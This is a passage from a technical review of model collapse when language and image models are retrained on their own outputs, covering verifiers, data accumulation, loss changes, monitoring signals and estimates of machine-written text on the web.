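These results are consistent with the limit of 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume random errors, which become diluted and partly cancel, and ask whether the total error stays bounded over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a constant bias and ask whether one model keeps improving as its dataset grows. Language models probably have both kinds of error. Sampling produces random errors, while a low temperature or a judge biased toward long answers shifts the data in the same direction every round. Keeping the original data may not protect well enough against this bias in the long run. In the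 analysis by Marchi and colleagues, a loop that kept its original data still narrowed to a few outputs when the temperature was below 1. The four accumulated rounds at a temperature of 0.3 on TinyStories were probably too few to show this.

In 2023 Bertrand and colleagues studied loops that do not accumulate data. They proved that training each round on a mixture of real and newly generated data is stable if the first model is already close to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. Barzilai and Shamir note in *When Models Don't Collapse* that most of the training data in that proof is real in every round. The proof does not show that a loop with less real data must fail, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading a condition of this kind as a minimum requirement.

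Alemohammad and colleagues retrained their image generators in three ways: without real images, with the same real images each round, and with new real images each round. They concluded that reusing the same real images only delays the decline, and that the outcome with new ones depends on how many are added each round. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, almost all of these experiments used a fixed amount of data from the latest model and discarded earlier synthetic images. The pessimistic conclusion of Alemohammad and colleagues therefore applies mainly to training loops that don't keep earlier synthetic images.

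### What a single outside data point prevents

A result published in *Physical Review Letters* sounds much more optimistic. King's College London's May 2026 press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, said that one data point from outside the loop could prevent collapse "in all cases". The study's preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), supports a narrower claim.

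They studied exponential families, a group of statistical models that includes the bell curve. Each model has a limited number of adjustable parameters, and fitting it means making certain averages, such as the share of trips by car, match the data. In every round, the current model generates $M$ items, and the developer adds $m$ items from an outside source and refits the model. One outside data point means $m = 1$, or one new outside item in every round.

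Without outside data, the averages wander at random until the model collapses, as in simple resampling. With outside data, each round also pulls the parameters slightly towards the outside source. This works however large $M$ is. In a larger batch, one outside item has less influence, about $1/M$ per round, but the variance of the random wandering is also about $1/M$ per round. The balance between the two effects therefore depends on $m$, not $M$.

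Avoiding collapse is not the same as staying accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive how likely each parameter value is in the long run:

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $q$ is the outside distribution and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model with parameters $\theta$ is from it. Suppose travel problems mention only cars and trains, in equal shares. For this two-item case, the formula gives the model's share of cars a typical deviation of

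$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2m+1}}$$

With one outside problem per round, the deviation is 29 percentage points. The share of cars is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the model almost never gets stuck on one vehicle, but its mix is not a reliable estimate of the true one. With 50 outside problems per round, the deviation falls to 5 points, about as accurate as an estimate from 101 real problems, even if each model also trains on a million synthetic ones.

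Rare items disappear much more easily. If ferries make up 0.1% of real trips, one outside problem per round would involve a ferry about once in 1,000 rounds, so ferries would be missing from the synthetic problems most of the time.

We can't conclude from this result that a chatbot needs only one human text. A model with two possible outputs can learn something about its only parameter from any outside item, but a language model can't learn chemistry or Turkish grammar from one travel problem. The result also describes the long run. The parameters move at a rate of about $1/M$ per round, so with a million synthetic items the balance takes on the order of a million rounds to develop. Jangjoo and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the model, and that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes. In the later work, the researchers found similar behaviour in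 restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but they have yet to test larger networks.

### How quickly the real share can shrink

Barzilai and Shamir (NeurIPS 2025) study a loop that accumulates data, starting with $n$ real items and adding $n$ synthetic ones per round, with no new real data. They prove that if $n$ grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, the model's error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, with no further dependence on the number of rounds, even as the real share of the data approaches zero.

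Barzilai and Shamir's proof requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters can only slightly change its output. They built artificial examples without this property, in which the first model was almost perfect and the second was badly wrong, even though the training set still contained all the real data. In one example, real items lie between 0 and 1, but the first model has a tiny chance of producing an item between 2 and 3. If one such item enters the training set, the best fit puts a tall, narrow spike of probability on it. They argue that neural networks mostly meet the proof's conditions, at least approximately. However, the proof also requires the data to determine every parameter, which is doubtful for a network with billions of them.

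In practice, new real data keeps arriving, but developers often cannot tell it apart from synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for bell curves. In round $t$, a share $r_t$ of the new batch is real, the rest comes from the current model, and the developer fits the next model to everything collected so far without knowing which items are which. With batches of equal size, the error goes to zero if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

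$$\sum_t \frac{r_t}{t}$$

The batch makes up about $1/t$ of all the data, so $r_t/t$ is the share of new real information that the round adds. Any constant share above zero meets the condition. A shrinking share meets it only if it shrinks very slowly:

| Real share of the batch in round $t$ | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 10,000 | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | No |
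| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 32% | 10% | 1% | No |
| $1/\ln(t+2)$ | 40% | 22% | 11% | Yes |

In the second row, with 1,000 items per batch, the developer would have collected almost 200,000 new real items after 10,000 rounds. Those items alone would give a very accurate estimate, but they are not enough when mixed in among 10 million unlabelled ones. Even in the cases marked "No", the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its value after the first round, as Turgeman and Tirer prove.

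Meeting the condition may also be of little practical use, because improvement can be extremely slow. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error shrinks as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Below half, the rate depends on the real share:

| Real share of every batch | Increase in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Over 50% | about 2 times |
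| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | about 10¹⁵ times |

With a 10% share of real data, the error in the simulation rose by 25% before it began to fall. After a million items, the estimate was roughly as good as one from 100 real items, although the pool contained about 100,000 real ones.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Every run that received new real images produced better images than the first model. The run without them never improved, but it did not collapse. When synthetic images made up a large share of the training data, the improvement stopped after some rounds, which the theory does not predict. The theory assumes that the bell curve can represent the data exactly, so it leaves out the lasting errors of a model that can't fit its data exactly.

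*Model Non-Collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for data in categories, such as words or vehicles. Even when new real samples prevent collapse, the loss without knowing which samples are real can grow without limit, relative to the loss with that knowledge, as the batches get larger. A developer who generates the synthetic data can avoid this extra loss by labeling each item as real or synthetic, but text collected from the web usually has no such label.

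## Checking outputs and changing the training loss between rounds

Keeping older data limits the damage from training on synthetic text. Checking that text between rounds can also improve the model, as long as the check adds information that the model's own samples lack, such as an answer key, the results of running code, or human-written references.

### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

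Zelikman and colleagues (2022) described an early loop of this kind in *STaR*. It starts from questions that have known final answers but no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a solution to each question.
2. A program keeps every solution whose final answer matches the key.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a solution that leads to it.
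4. The developers remove the hints and fine-tune the original model on the collected solutions. The new model starts the next round.

They tested the loop on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, using a model with 6 billion parameters. The model scored 36.6% when its prompt contained worked examples. The loop raised this to 72.5%, or 68.8% without the hints. Fine-tuning the same model to give answers without working reached 60.0%. Both methods used the same answer key, so the extra 12.5 points came from training on the model's own working.

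On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess matches the answer key one time in five, and the loop then trains the next model on the reasoning that came with the guess, whether or not it is sound.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, scaled up the idea with a method called ReST-EM. In each round, the model writes many solutions to each problem, a program keeps the correct ones, and the developers fine-tune the base model on them. On MATH's competition problems, the model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%. Repeating the loop therefore helped slightly more than sampling more solutions at once, probably because a better model solves some problems that the earlier one could not.

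### When the model also writes the problems

An answer key only covers a fixed set of questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has one model both pose and solve problems, with a program interpreter as the verifier. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, and the solver has to find whichever one is missing. For the 300 km trip at 60 km/h with a half-hour stop, the program could be `distance / speed + stop`, the input (300, 60, 0.5) and the output 5.5. If the input is missing, the interpreter also accepts (220, 40, 0), because the program returns 5.5 for it too. The answers stay correct over any number of rounds, but the method only covers problems that a program can express.

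*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops the interpreter. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the solver, answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label. If a share $s$ of the attempts agrees with that label, the challenger's main reward is

$$1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0.2 when nine in ten do. The challenger therefore learns to write problems at the edge of the solver's ability, where the most common answer is least reliable. Label accuracy, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The solver's test scores still rose over those rounds, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the decline.

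### How unreliable a verifier can be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many mistakes a verifier can make. Suppose a share $e$ of the generated answers is wrong, and the verifier passes a share $t$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones. The kept data contain more right answers than wrong ones when $(1-e)t > ef$, which means

$$e < \frac{t}{t+f}$$

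They call the right-hand side the breakdown point. Without a verifier, $t$ and $f$ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 50%. A verifier that passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 90%. In their theory of yes-or-no questions with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained below the breakdown point always makes the best possible decision, while one trained above it learns the opposite of the truth. Real datasets are finite, so the change is more gradual. In one simulation with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 examples gave a better model than training on a larger set.

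They then tested a transformer trained on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. It got 20.2% of them right to within 1%. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original, but selecting the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the original at a breakdown point of about 0.65. A verifier that kept every right answer could therefore let through about 54% of the wrong ones without making the new model worse than the original.

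For news summaries, a stronger model was not a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a news dataset, had it summarise every article and compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Choosing those most similar to the human summaries worked best. A fine-tuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices were no better than random selection. Llama-2 did better when it chose its own training summaries, probably because it favoured examples that were easy to learn from and because the additional articles gave it new material. A developer without reference answers should therefore test a verifier on a labelled sample and estimate $t$ and $f$ before relying on it.

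### Using the same biased verifier for many rounds

Those experiments covered one round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a linear regression that is repeatedly refit to its own samples after a verifier has filtered them. The verifier can only accept or reject each sample, according to how well it fits the verifier's beliefs. Each round moves the model a fixed fraction of the way towards those beliefs.

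For example, suppose real trips include an average stop of 30 minutes, the verifier's beliefs correspond to 35, and each round halves the model's distance from 35:

| Round | Weak model's estimate | Error | Good model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 31.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 8.8 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 35.5 | 5.5 | 34.8 | 4.8 |
| Limit | 35.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 |

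The weak model keeps improving, but the good one improves for a single round and then gets worse. With a stricter verifier, the model reaches the same limit sooner. The random error disappears only if the number of accepted samples grows from round to round. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning with a reward model as the filter. Performance rose and then fell when the amount of data stayed the same each round, while increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains.

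Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the outputs a classifier judged most realistic. The generator's error on a standard measure of image quality fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The best classifier had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the generator learned from them indirectly. With weaker classifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. They also tested a 135-million-parameter language model on news summaries, using a verifier that compared each summary with a human one. Scores rose for several of the 15 rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain.

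A bias that isn't tied to a fixed standard can do more harm, because it adds up over rounds. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of repeatedly estimating an average, each with an expected squared error of 0.01 per round. One had only random error. In the other, a constant bias caused half of the squared error. After ten rounds, the expected squared error of the first method is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The biased method reaches 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 from random error plus 10² × 0.005 = 0.5 from bias, or 0.55 in total.

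### A model's own confidence as the filter

Checking outputs would be simpler if a model could do it itself. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that filtering outputs by the model's internal confidence can prevent collapse, even with no real data in later rounds. They also prove that errors otherwise grow exponentially over the rounds unless the training data include enough real data. If each round raised the error by 20%, it would be about 6 times as large after ten rounds and 38 times as large after twenty.

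Their proof and the experiments concern different filters. As Sumit and colleagues describe it, Fu's method scores several candidate answers to each prompt with the fixed base model. The standard therefore stays the same from round to round, whereas it changes when each new model judges its own work. Sumit and colleagues tested a changing standard by keeping the half of each round's answers that the current model was most confident in. After five rounds, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, while a model trained on a random half showed almost no gap. This was a single run, but the retrained code models that reviewed their own programs also lost much of their ability.

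High confidence is also weak evidence of correctness. When Feng and colleagues had their eigenvalue model keep 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct to within 1% in 60.4% of cases. The candidate the model rated most likely was correct in only 19.2% of cases, slightly fewer than when the model wrote a single answer. Confidence can help choose among questions of varying difficulty, as it did for the summaries, but it is a poor substitute for checking against the correct answer when choosing among answers to one question.

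### Accuracy can rise while variety falls

Even a perfect verifier narrows the data if the model is better at some kinds of item. Suppose 70% of a model's travel problems involve cars, 20% trains and 10% ferries, and its answers are right 90%, 60% and 20% of the time respectively. The verifier keeps only the right answers. The next model copies the new mix of vehicles and makes half as many mistakes on each kind:

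| Round | Answers that are right | Cars | Trains | Ferries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 92% | 82% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 14% | 1.7% |

The model gets better at ferry problems but writes far fewer of them. The remedy is a quota for each category. Yi and colleagues, for example, kept the best tenth of the images of each digit instead of the best tenth overall.

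A biased verifier narrows the data even when the developer keeps everything from earlier rounds, as Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Suppose real trips average 300 km with a standard deviation of 50 km, and a verifier rejects the 16% furthest from 300 km. That is enough to halve the variance of the accepted trips. If each accepted batch is as large as the original data, the pool's variance after round $t$ is

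$$V_t = \frac{t\,V_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}V_{t-1}}{t+1} = V_{t-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2(t+1)}\right)$$

With the filter and accumulated data, the standard deviation falls from 50 km to 29 km after 10 rounds and 17 km after 100. Without the filter, accumulating data preserved over 98% of the variance in the long run. If each batch replaced the old data, ten filtered rounds would leave a standard deviation of under 2 km. Qiao and colleagues prove that filtering shrinks the variance to zero whether data is accumulated or replaced, but under accumulation it shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then very slowly.

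The work mainly concerns organisations such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against their own small and unrepresentative records. In a test with pictures of animals and vehicles, ten parties each had an uneven slice of the real images. After ten rounds, choosing images close to the centre of a local slice gave a quality score of 116, against 106 for random choice (lower is better), and a variety score of 0.35, against 0.48 (higher is better). A method that combined scores from all the parties without pooling their images reached 71 and 0.58. Choosing by local references beat random choice on pictures of faces, which resemble one another more, and when every party had a representative slice. The experiments in the main paper all use images, so how fast a text model would lose variety is unknown.

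### Skipping the words a model already predicts

A different approach leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, observed that a fine-tuned model gives much higher probabilities to its own text than to unseen text. Their truncated cross-entropy therefore ignores every token that the model already predicts with high confidence:

$$L(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

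where $p$ is the probability of the token that came next and $\gamma$ is a threshold, usually 0.9. If a model gives the words "The trip takes" probabilities of 0.95 and above and the number "5.5" a probability of 0.4, only the number contributes to the loss. In a simulated bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

The models reportedly tolerated 2.3 times more synthetic data. To measure this, the researchers divided human text into equal parts. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, the researchers added one new part of human text, and training continued. They then tested whether the model still knew facts from the first part, which later models had rewritten repeatedly. Each question paired a true continuation with a false one, and the model answered correctly if it gave the true one a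 higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, so they defined failure as a score below 75%.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model failed between the first and second rewriting with the ordinary loss, and after about three rewritings with the truncated loss. The factor of 2.3 compares the number of stages before one model crossed one threshold on one part of the data, so it doesn't mean that a developer can use 2.3 times as large a share of synthetic data. The paper's conclusion gives the factor as 1.7.

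Some of the truncated loss's advantage is unrelated to synthetic data. On Wikipedia text, the Llama model trained with it led by 1.9 points on average after the first stage, when all the data were human, and by 1.7 points after five rounds. On a mixed dataset that included mathematics and common-sense reasoning, its lead grew from 1.8 points to 2.6.

Sumit and colleagues also measured how such remedies affect a model's confidence. Their Qwen3-1.7B model was already overconfident, averaging 96% confidence with 57% accuracy, so any change that made it less confident would have looked like an improvement. They therefore first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy, then measured the gap that opened between the two over five rounds. They also measured ranking, the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a wrong one.

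| Training method | Confidence minus accuracy after 5 rounds | Ranking (0.711 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, two passes over each answer | +4.9 points | 0.704 |
| Ordinary loss, one pass | −1.7 | 0.727 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 |

Truncated cross-entropy kept the model's overall confidence about right, but it didn't clearly improve the ranking. Training on each answer only once did as well. Focal loss, which reduces the weight of confident tokens gradually instead of dropping them, improved the ranking but left the model underconfident. Replacing half of the answers with reference answers, a standard defence against collapse, had an even larger effect in the same direction.

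Adjusting the temperature in each round corrects most of this mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the entropy of the model's predictions matched that of the rescaled starting model, which requires no labelled answers. For focal loss, this cut the average mismatch from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 they achieved with labels. They compared the remedies on one small model and 600 questions. Their loop didn't check outputs for correctness, so the results don't show how these losses interact with a good verifier.

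### What to monitor, and when to go back a round

A developer running a loop needs several measurements, because each one misses some kinds of damage. Xie and Hu recommend tracking rare cases, diversity and the benefit of additional data in every round. The evidence on retrained models supports adding the others in this table:

| Signal | What to measure in every round |
|---|---|
| Held-out real text | Loss on the same human-written text, plus the same factual questions in more than one format |
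| Rare items | Counts of named rare categories, and whether their typical examples survive |
| Diversity | Entropy on fixed prompts, distinct short word sequences and the most common openings |
| Calibration | Confidence minus accuracy, after rescaling the first model |
| Verifier | Hand-checked samples of accepted and rejected items |
| Benefit of more data | Loss after training on half of the data and on all of it |

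Counting the outputs in a rare category can miss the loss of its typical examples. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on pictures of clothing. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of its output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The equivalent in the travel data would be problems that mention a ferry but are about driving to the harbour.

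They also predict such losses without running the whole loop. They train several models for a single round on datasets with different numbers of rare items and record how often each model then produces them. They use these rates to calculate how many rare items later training sets would contain. Suppose the next training set has 40 real travel problems, 5% of them about ferries, and 88 synthetic ones from a model that writes about ferries 2% of the time. It will contain 40 × 0.05 + 88 × 0.02 ≈ 3.8 ferry problems on average, compared with 6.4 if all 128 problems were real. They account for every possible count and repeat the calculation for six rounds to find the probability that typical rare items fall below half of their original share.

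In tests on artificial two-dimensional data, these forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten kinds of model. They were off by 16.4 points for the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, but a short trial over several rounds revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on text. For a language model, it would require many small fine-tuning runs, which is practical only for a few important categories.

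Xie and Hu suggest green, amber and red ranges for each signal. When a signal is in the red range, the developer reduces the share of synthetic data, samples more widely, adds real data and finally returns to the last stable model. This advice is untested. Sampling more widely should mean raising the temperature towards 1 but not above it, since a temperature above 1 also distorts the data.

The ranges should reflect the noise in each test. On 600 questions with an accuracy of 57%, the standard error is 2 points, so a fall to 55% could be chance, but a fall to 51% is a good reason to stop. Going back to the previous round's model early is easier than repairing the model later, since retrained models recovered less from the same brief repair after eight rounds than after two. Going back requires saving every round's weights, training data and sampling settings. The developer should change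 something before trying again, because the same verifier and settings are likely to produce the same decline.

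## Machine-written text on the open web as training data

Repeated retraining on model output could happen on the open web without anyone planning it. People publish text that models wrote, archives such as Common Crawl copy it, and developers train new models on the copies. Researchers create this loop deliberately in experiments. How closely the web resembles those experiments depends on how much of its text models have written and how much of that text remains after filtering.

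### How much of the web models have written

Every large measurement of machine-written text on the web relies on detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tests three commercial detectors and defines two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-written text that a detector labels as machine-written, and the false negative rate is the share of machine-written text that it labels as human-written.

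In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from July 2026. They used a detector called Open Pangram and counted any page that scored at least 0.2 out of 1 as written with AI, which includes human drafts that a model edited heavily. Open Pangram agreed with its developer's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement because most pages are human-written.

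Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, and corrected for the detectors' errors. If a detector catches a share $s$ of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the formula for the share of items that a verifier keeps also gives the share of pages that the detector flags. Solving it for the true machine-written share $\theta$ gives

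$$\theta = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

If a detector flags 25% of pages, catches 72% of machine-written ones and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others, the true share of machine-written pages is (25 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate $f$ from pages archived before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, and the detection rate $s$ from benchmarks of labelled text. Their full method applies this correction separately by language and kind of page.

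Other studies count only new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive and tested the longest paragraph of each page. Graphite, a marketing agency, tested 55,400 articles for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) and counted those that were mostly machine-written. An earlier version of that study, described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used a single detector with a 4.2% false positive rate and gave slightly higher figures. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites by combining the scores of 15 pages from each.

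| Study | What it counts | False positive rate | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 snapshot | about 1% | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 4.5% on English-only pages, before correction | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites new in the first half of 2025 | none in their tests on texts over 50 words | 35% |
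| Graphite | English articles new in early 2026 | 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites new in early 2026 | 0.12% of sites | 20.9% |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from whether one counts all pages or only new ones. Among the July 2026 pages in Pew's sample, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine authorship, compared with 10% of all pages. If the dated pages were typical, about 29% (10/35) of the July 2026 pages would be that recent. This estimate is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

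Graphite's figure is the highest even though it leaves out lightly edited text, probably because it covers only articles, which companies produce in bulk to attract search traffic. The figure from He and Govindan is low because a site counts only if most of its text is machine-written.

The gap between Pew's figure and that of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages, about three times Pew's 10%, though both used the same main detector on pages from almost the same month. Correcting Pew's figure for a 1% false positive rate and a detector that catches 72% of machine-written pages raises it only to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues tested only the main text of each page and dropped pages where it was under 500 characters. Pew tested all the body text, including menus and notices, which may make machine-written text harder to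 detect. The two teams also set different thresholds for the detector.

The 24% estimate is less certain than its reported range of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. According to the team's model, the second detector did barely better than chance on real web pages, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-written benchmark text, so the correction for those pages is large, and it relies on a single benchmark of text from 2023 models.

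The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite estimates that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. A constant share of new articles would keep raising the share of all pages, but it doesn't explain why the rise sped up. The faster rise may come from business pages, shops and rewritten old pages, which Graphite does not count.

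Machine-written text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. The share is 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least-linked ones, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Developers can therefore change the share in their training data severalfold by choosing which sites to include, before they run a detector.

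### What reaches a training set

Developers discard most of what they crawl. *Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion web documents and had about 10 billion left after filtering and deduplication. The machine-written share of the remaining text could be higher or lower than on the web. Suppose 24% of pages are machine-written and the filters keep 10% of the human-written pages. If they keep 5% of the machine-written pages, the final machine-written share is 14%. If they keep 20%, because fluent, tidy text scores well, the share is 39%.

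The best available evidence suggests that much machine-written text passes the filters used to select training data. He and Govindan counted a site only if 15 of its pages passed several filters, including one that developers had built to select training text for a language model. Their 20.9% is therefore a share of sites with text that such a filter accepts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that public filtering pipelines check a document's form but not whether its content is correct. Deduplication removes copied pages, but a model can write many different pages on the same subject.

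All five studies count pages, articles or sites, but training sets are measured in tokens. If machine-written pages are longer than average, they make up a larger share of the tokens than of the pages.

### Old archives, provenance records and watermarks

The simplest safeguard is to use web snapshots from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The snapshot must be that old, not just the site, because an old address can later host machine-written text. Of the 2,470 mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found in Bing search results, 68% had an archived page from before 2023. One address had belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

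Old web snapshots contain nothing about later events, and a developer who needs more text than they provide must train on the same text repeatedly, with diminishing returns. The snapshots may also include machine translation, which He and Govindan note is common on the web in languages with few online resources. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old snapshots as a permanent base and check newer text more strictly.

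Provenance records show where a text came from. A developer can easily label its own synthetic data, which avoids the extra loss from an unlabelled mixture. For public text, Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof of human origin, similar to the C2PA standard, which attaches a signed history to a file. They did not test this as a data filter. It would be useful only if many publishers adopted it, since nothing can be inferred from a missing record. A person could also still sign text that a chatbot wrote.

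A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model adds as it writes. In one common design, a secret rule marks half the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A human text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If the model picks green tokens 70% of the time, the text contains about 140, far too many to be chance. The pattern weakens when someone edits the text or has another model paraphrase it, and it is present only if the provider adds it. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws requiring them will be enough.

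### Detectors and the human text they remove

Detectors can be applied to any text, but filtering with one also removes human writing. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are machine-written and the detector has a 1% false positive rate. Even if it catches every machine-written site, about one in six of the sites it flags is human-written.

The rates that Visokay and colleagues measured show how much this varies by type of page. Suppose a developer uses Open Pangram to filter 1,000 pages of each type, and it catches 72% of the machine-written ones:

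| | English-only pages | Pages in English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages at the start | 328 | 202 |
| Machine-written pages removed | 236 | 145 |
| Human pages removed | 30 | 227 |
| Machine-written share afterwards | 13% | 9% |

On English-only pages, the filter removes about eight machine-written pages for every human-written one. On bilingual pages, where its false positive rate was 28.5%, it removes more human-written pages than machine-written ones. The errors also recur on the same sites. He and Govindan's method misclassified a website that hosts the Bible, because the text appears so often in language models' training data that the detector rates it as predictable. A filter with this fault would remove some of the best-known human writing.

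Text from newer models is also harder to detect. He and Govindan generated test sites with nine models released in 2026, and their method, which uses an open detector, missed every site written by five of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In a separate test, a commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages but cost about $100. At that price, checking a billion pages would cost about $75 million, compared with roughly $200,000 for the open detector. Filtering with an open detector would therefore remove text from old models and leave text from the newest ones. The machine-written share of the web may also be higher than estimates based on open detectors.

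*SynthSentry*, from Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), scores a whole collection of documents instead of single pages, so that errors on individual documents partly average out. It measures three things: the variety of words, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Machine-written text tends to have fewer rare sequences and to produce less disagreement. The score is the distance from a reference sample of text from before generative models were common:

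$$s = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ contains the three measurements, $\mu$ their averages in the reference sample and $\Sigma$ their variances and correlations. If the measurements are uncorrelated, and the collection is 2, 2 and 1 standard deviations from the reference, the score is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

The score ranked collections by contamination almost as well when the text came from model families it had not been tuned on. Legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, so the threshold has to be set for each field. A simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended until the team corrected it. Developers also risk removing too much text. If 10% of a collection is synthetic and the developer removes 20%, at least half of the removed text is human. Myakala and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on contaminated data and found that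 the contamination did not reduce its accuracy, so they could not show that removing it helps. Their tests were small and used text from a single round of generation.

### When several models learn from one another

The web contains the output of many models, so the others might dilute one model's mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tests this idea. Hodel and West split a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, pooled and shuffled what the copies wrote, and divided it among them again for the next round of training.

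A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it trained on all the data. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 did poorly at first but improved, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds. Larger models collapsed faster alone and gained more from being in a group. Adding 10% real text in each round also helped, but less than having more models.

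Variety may not be the only cause. The total amount of training was fixed, so each of the 16 models took about a sixteenth of the steps in each round and probably drifted less from its starting point. The copies also differed only in their training text, while commercial models train on heavily overlapping web data.

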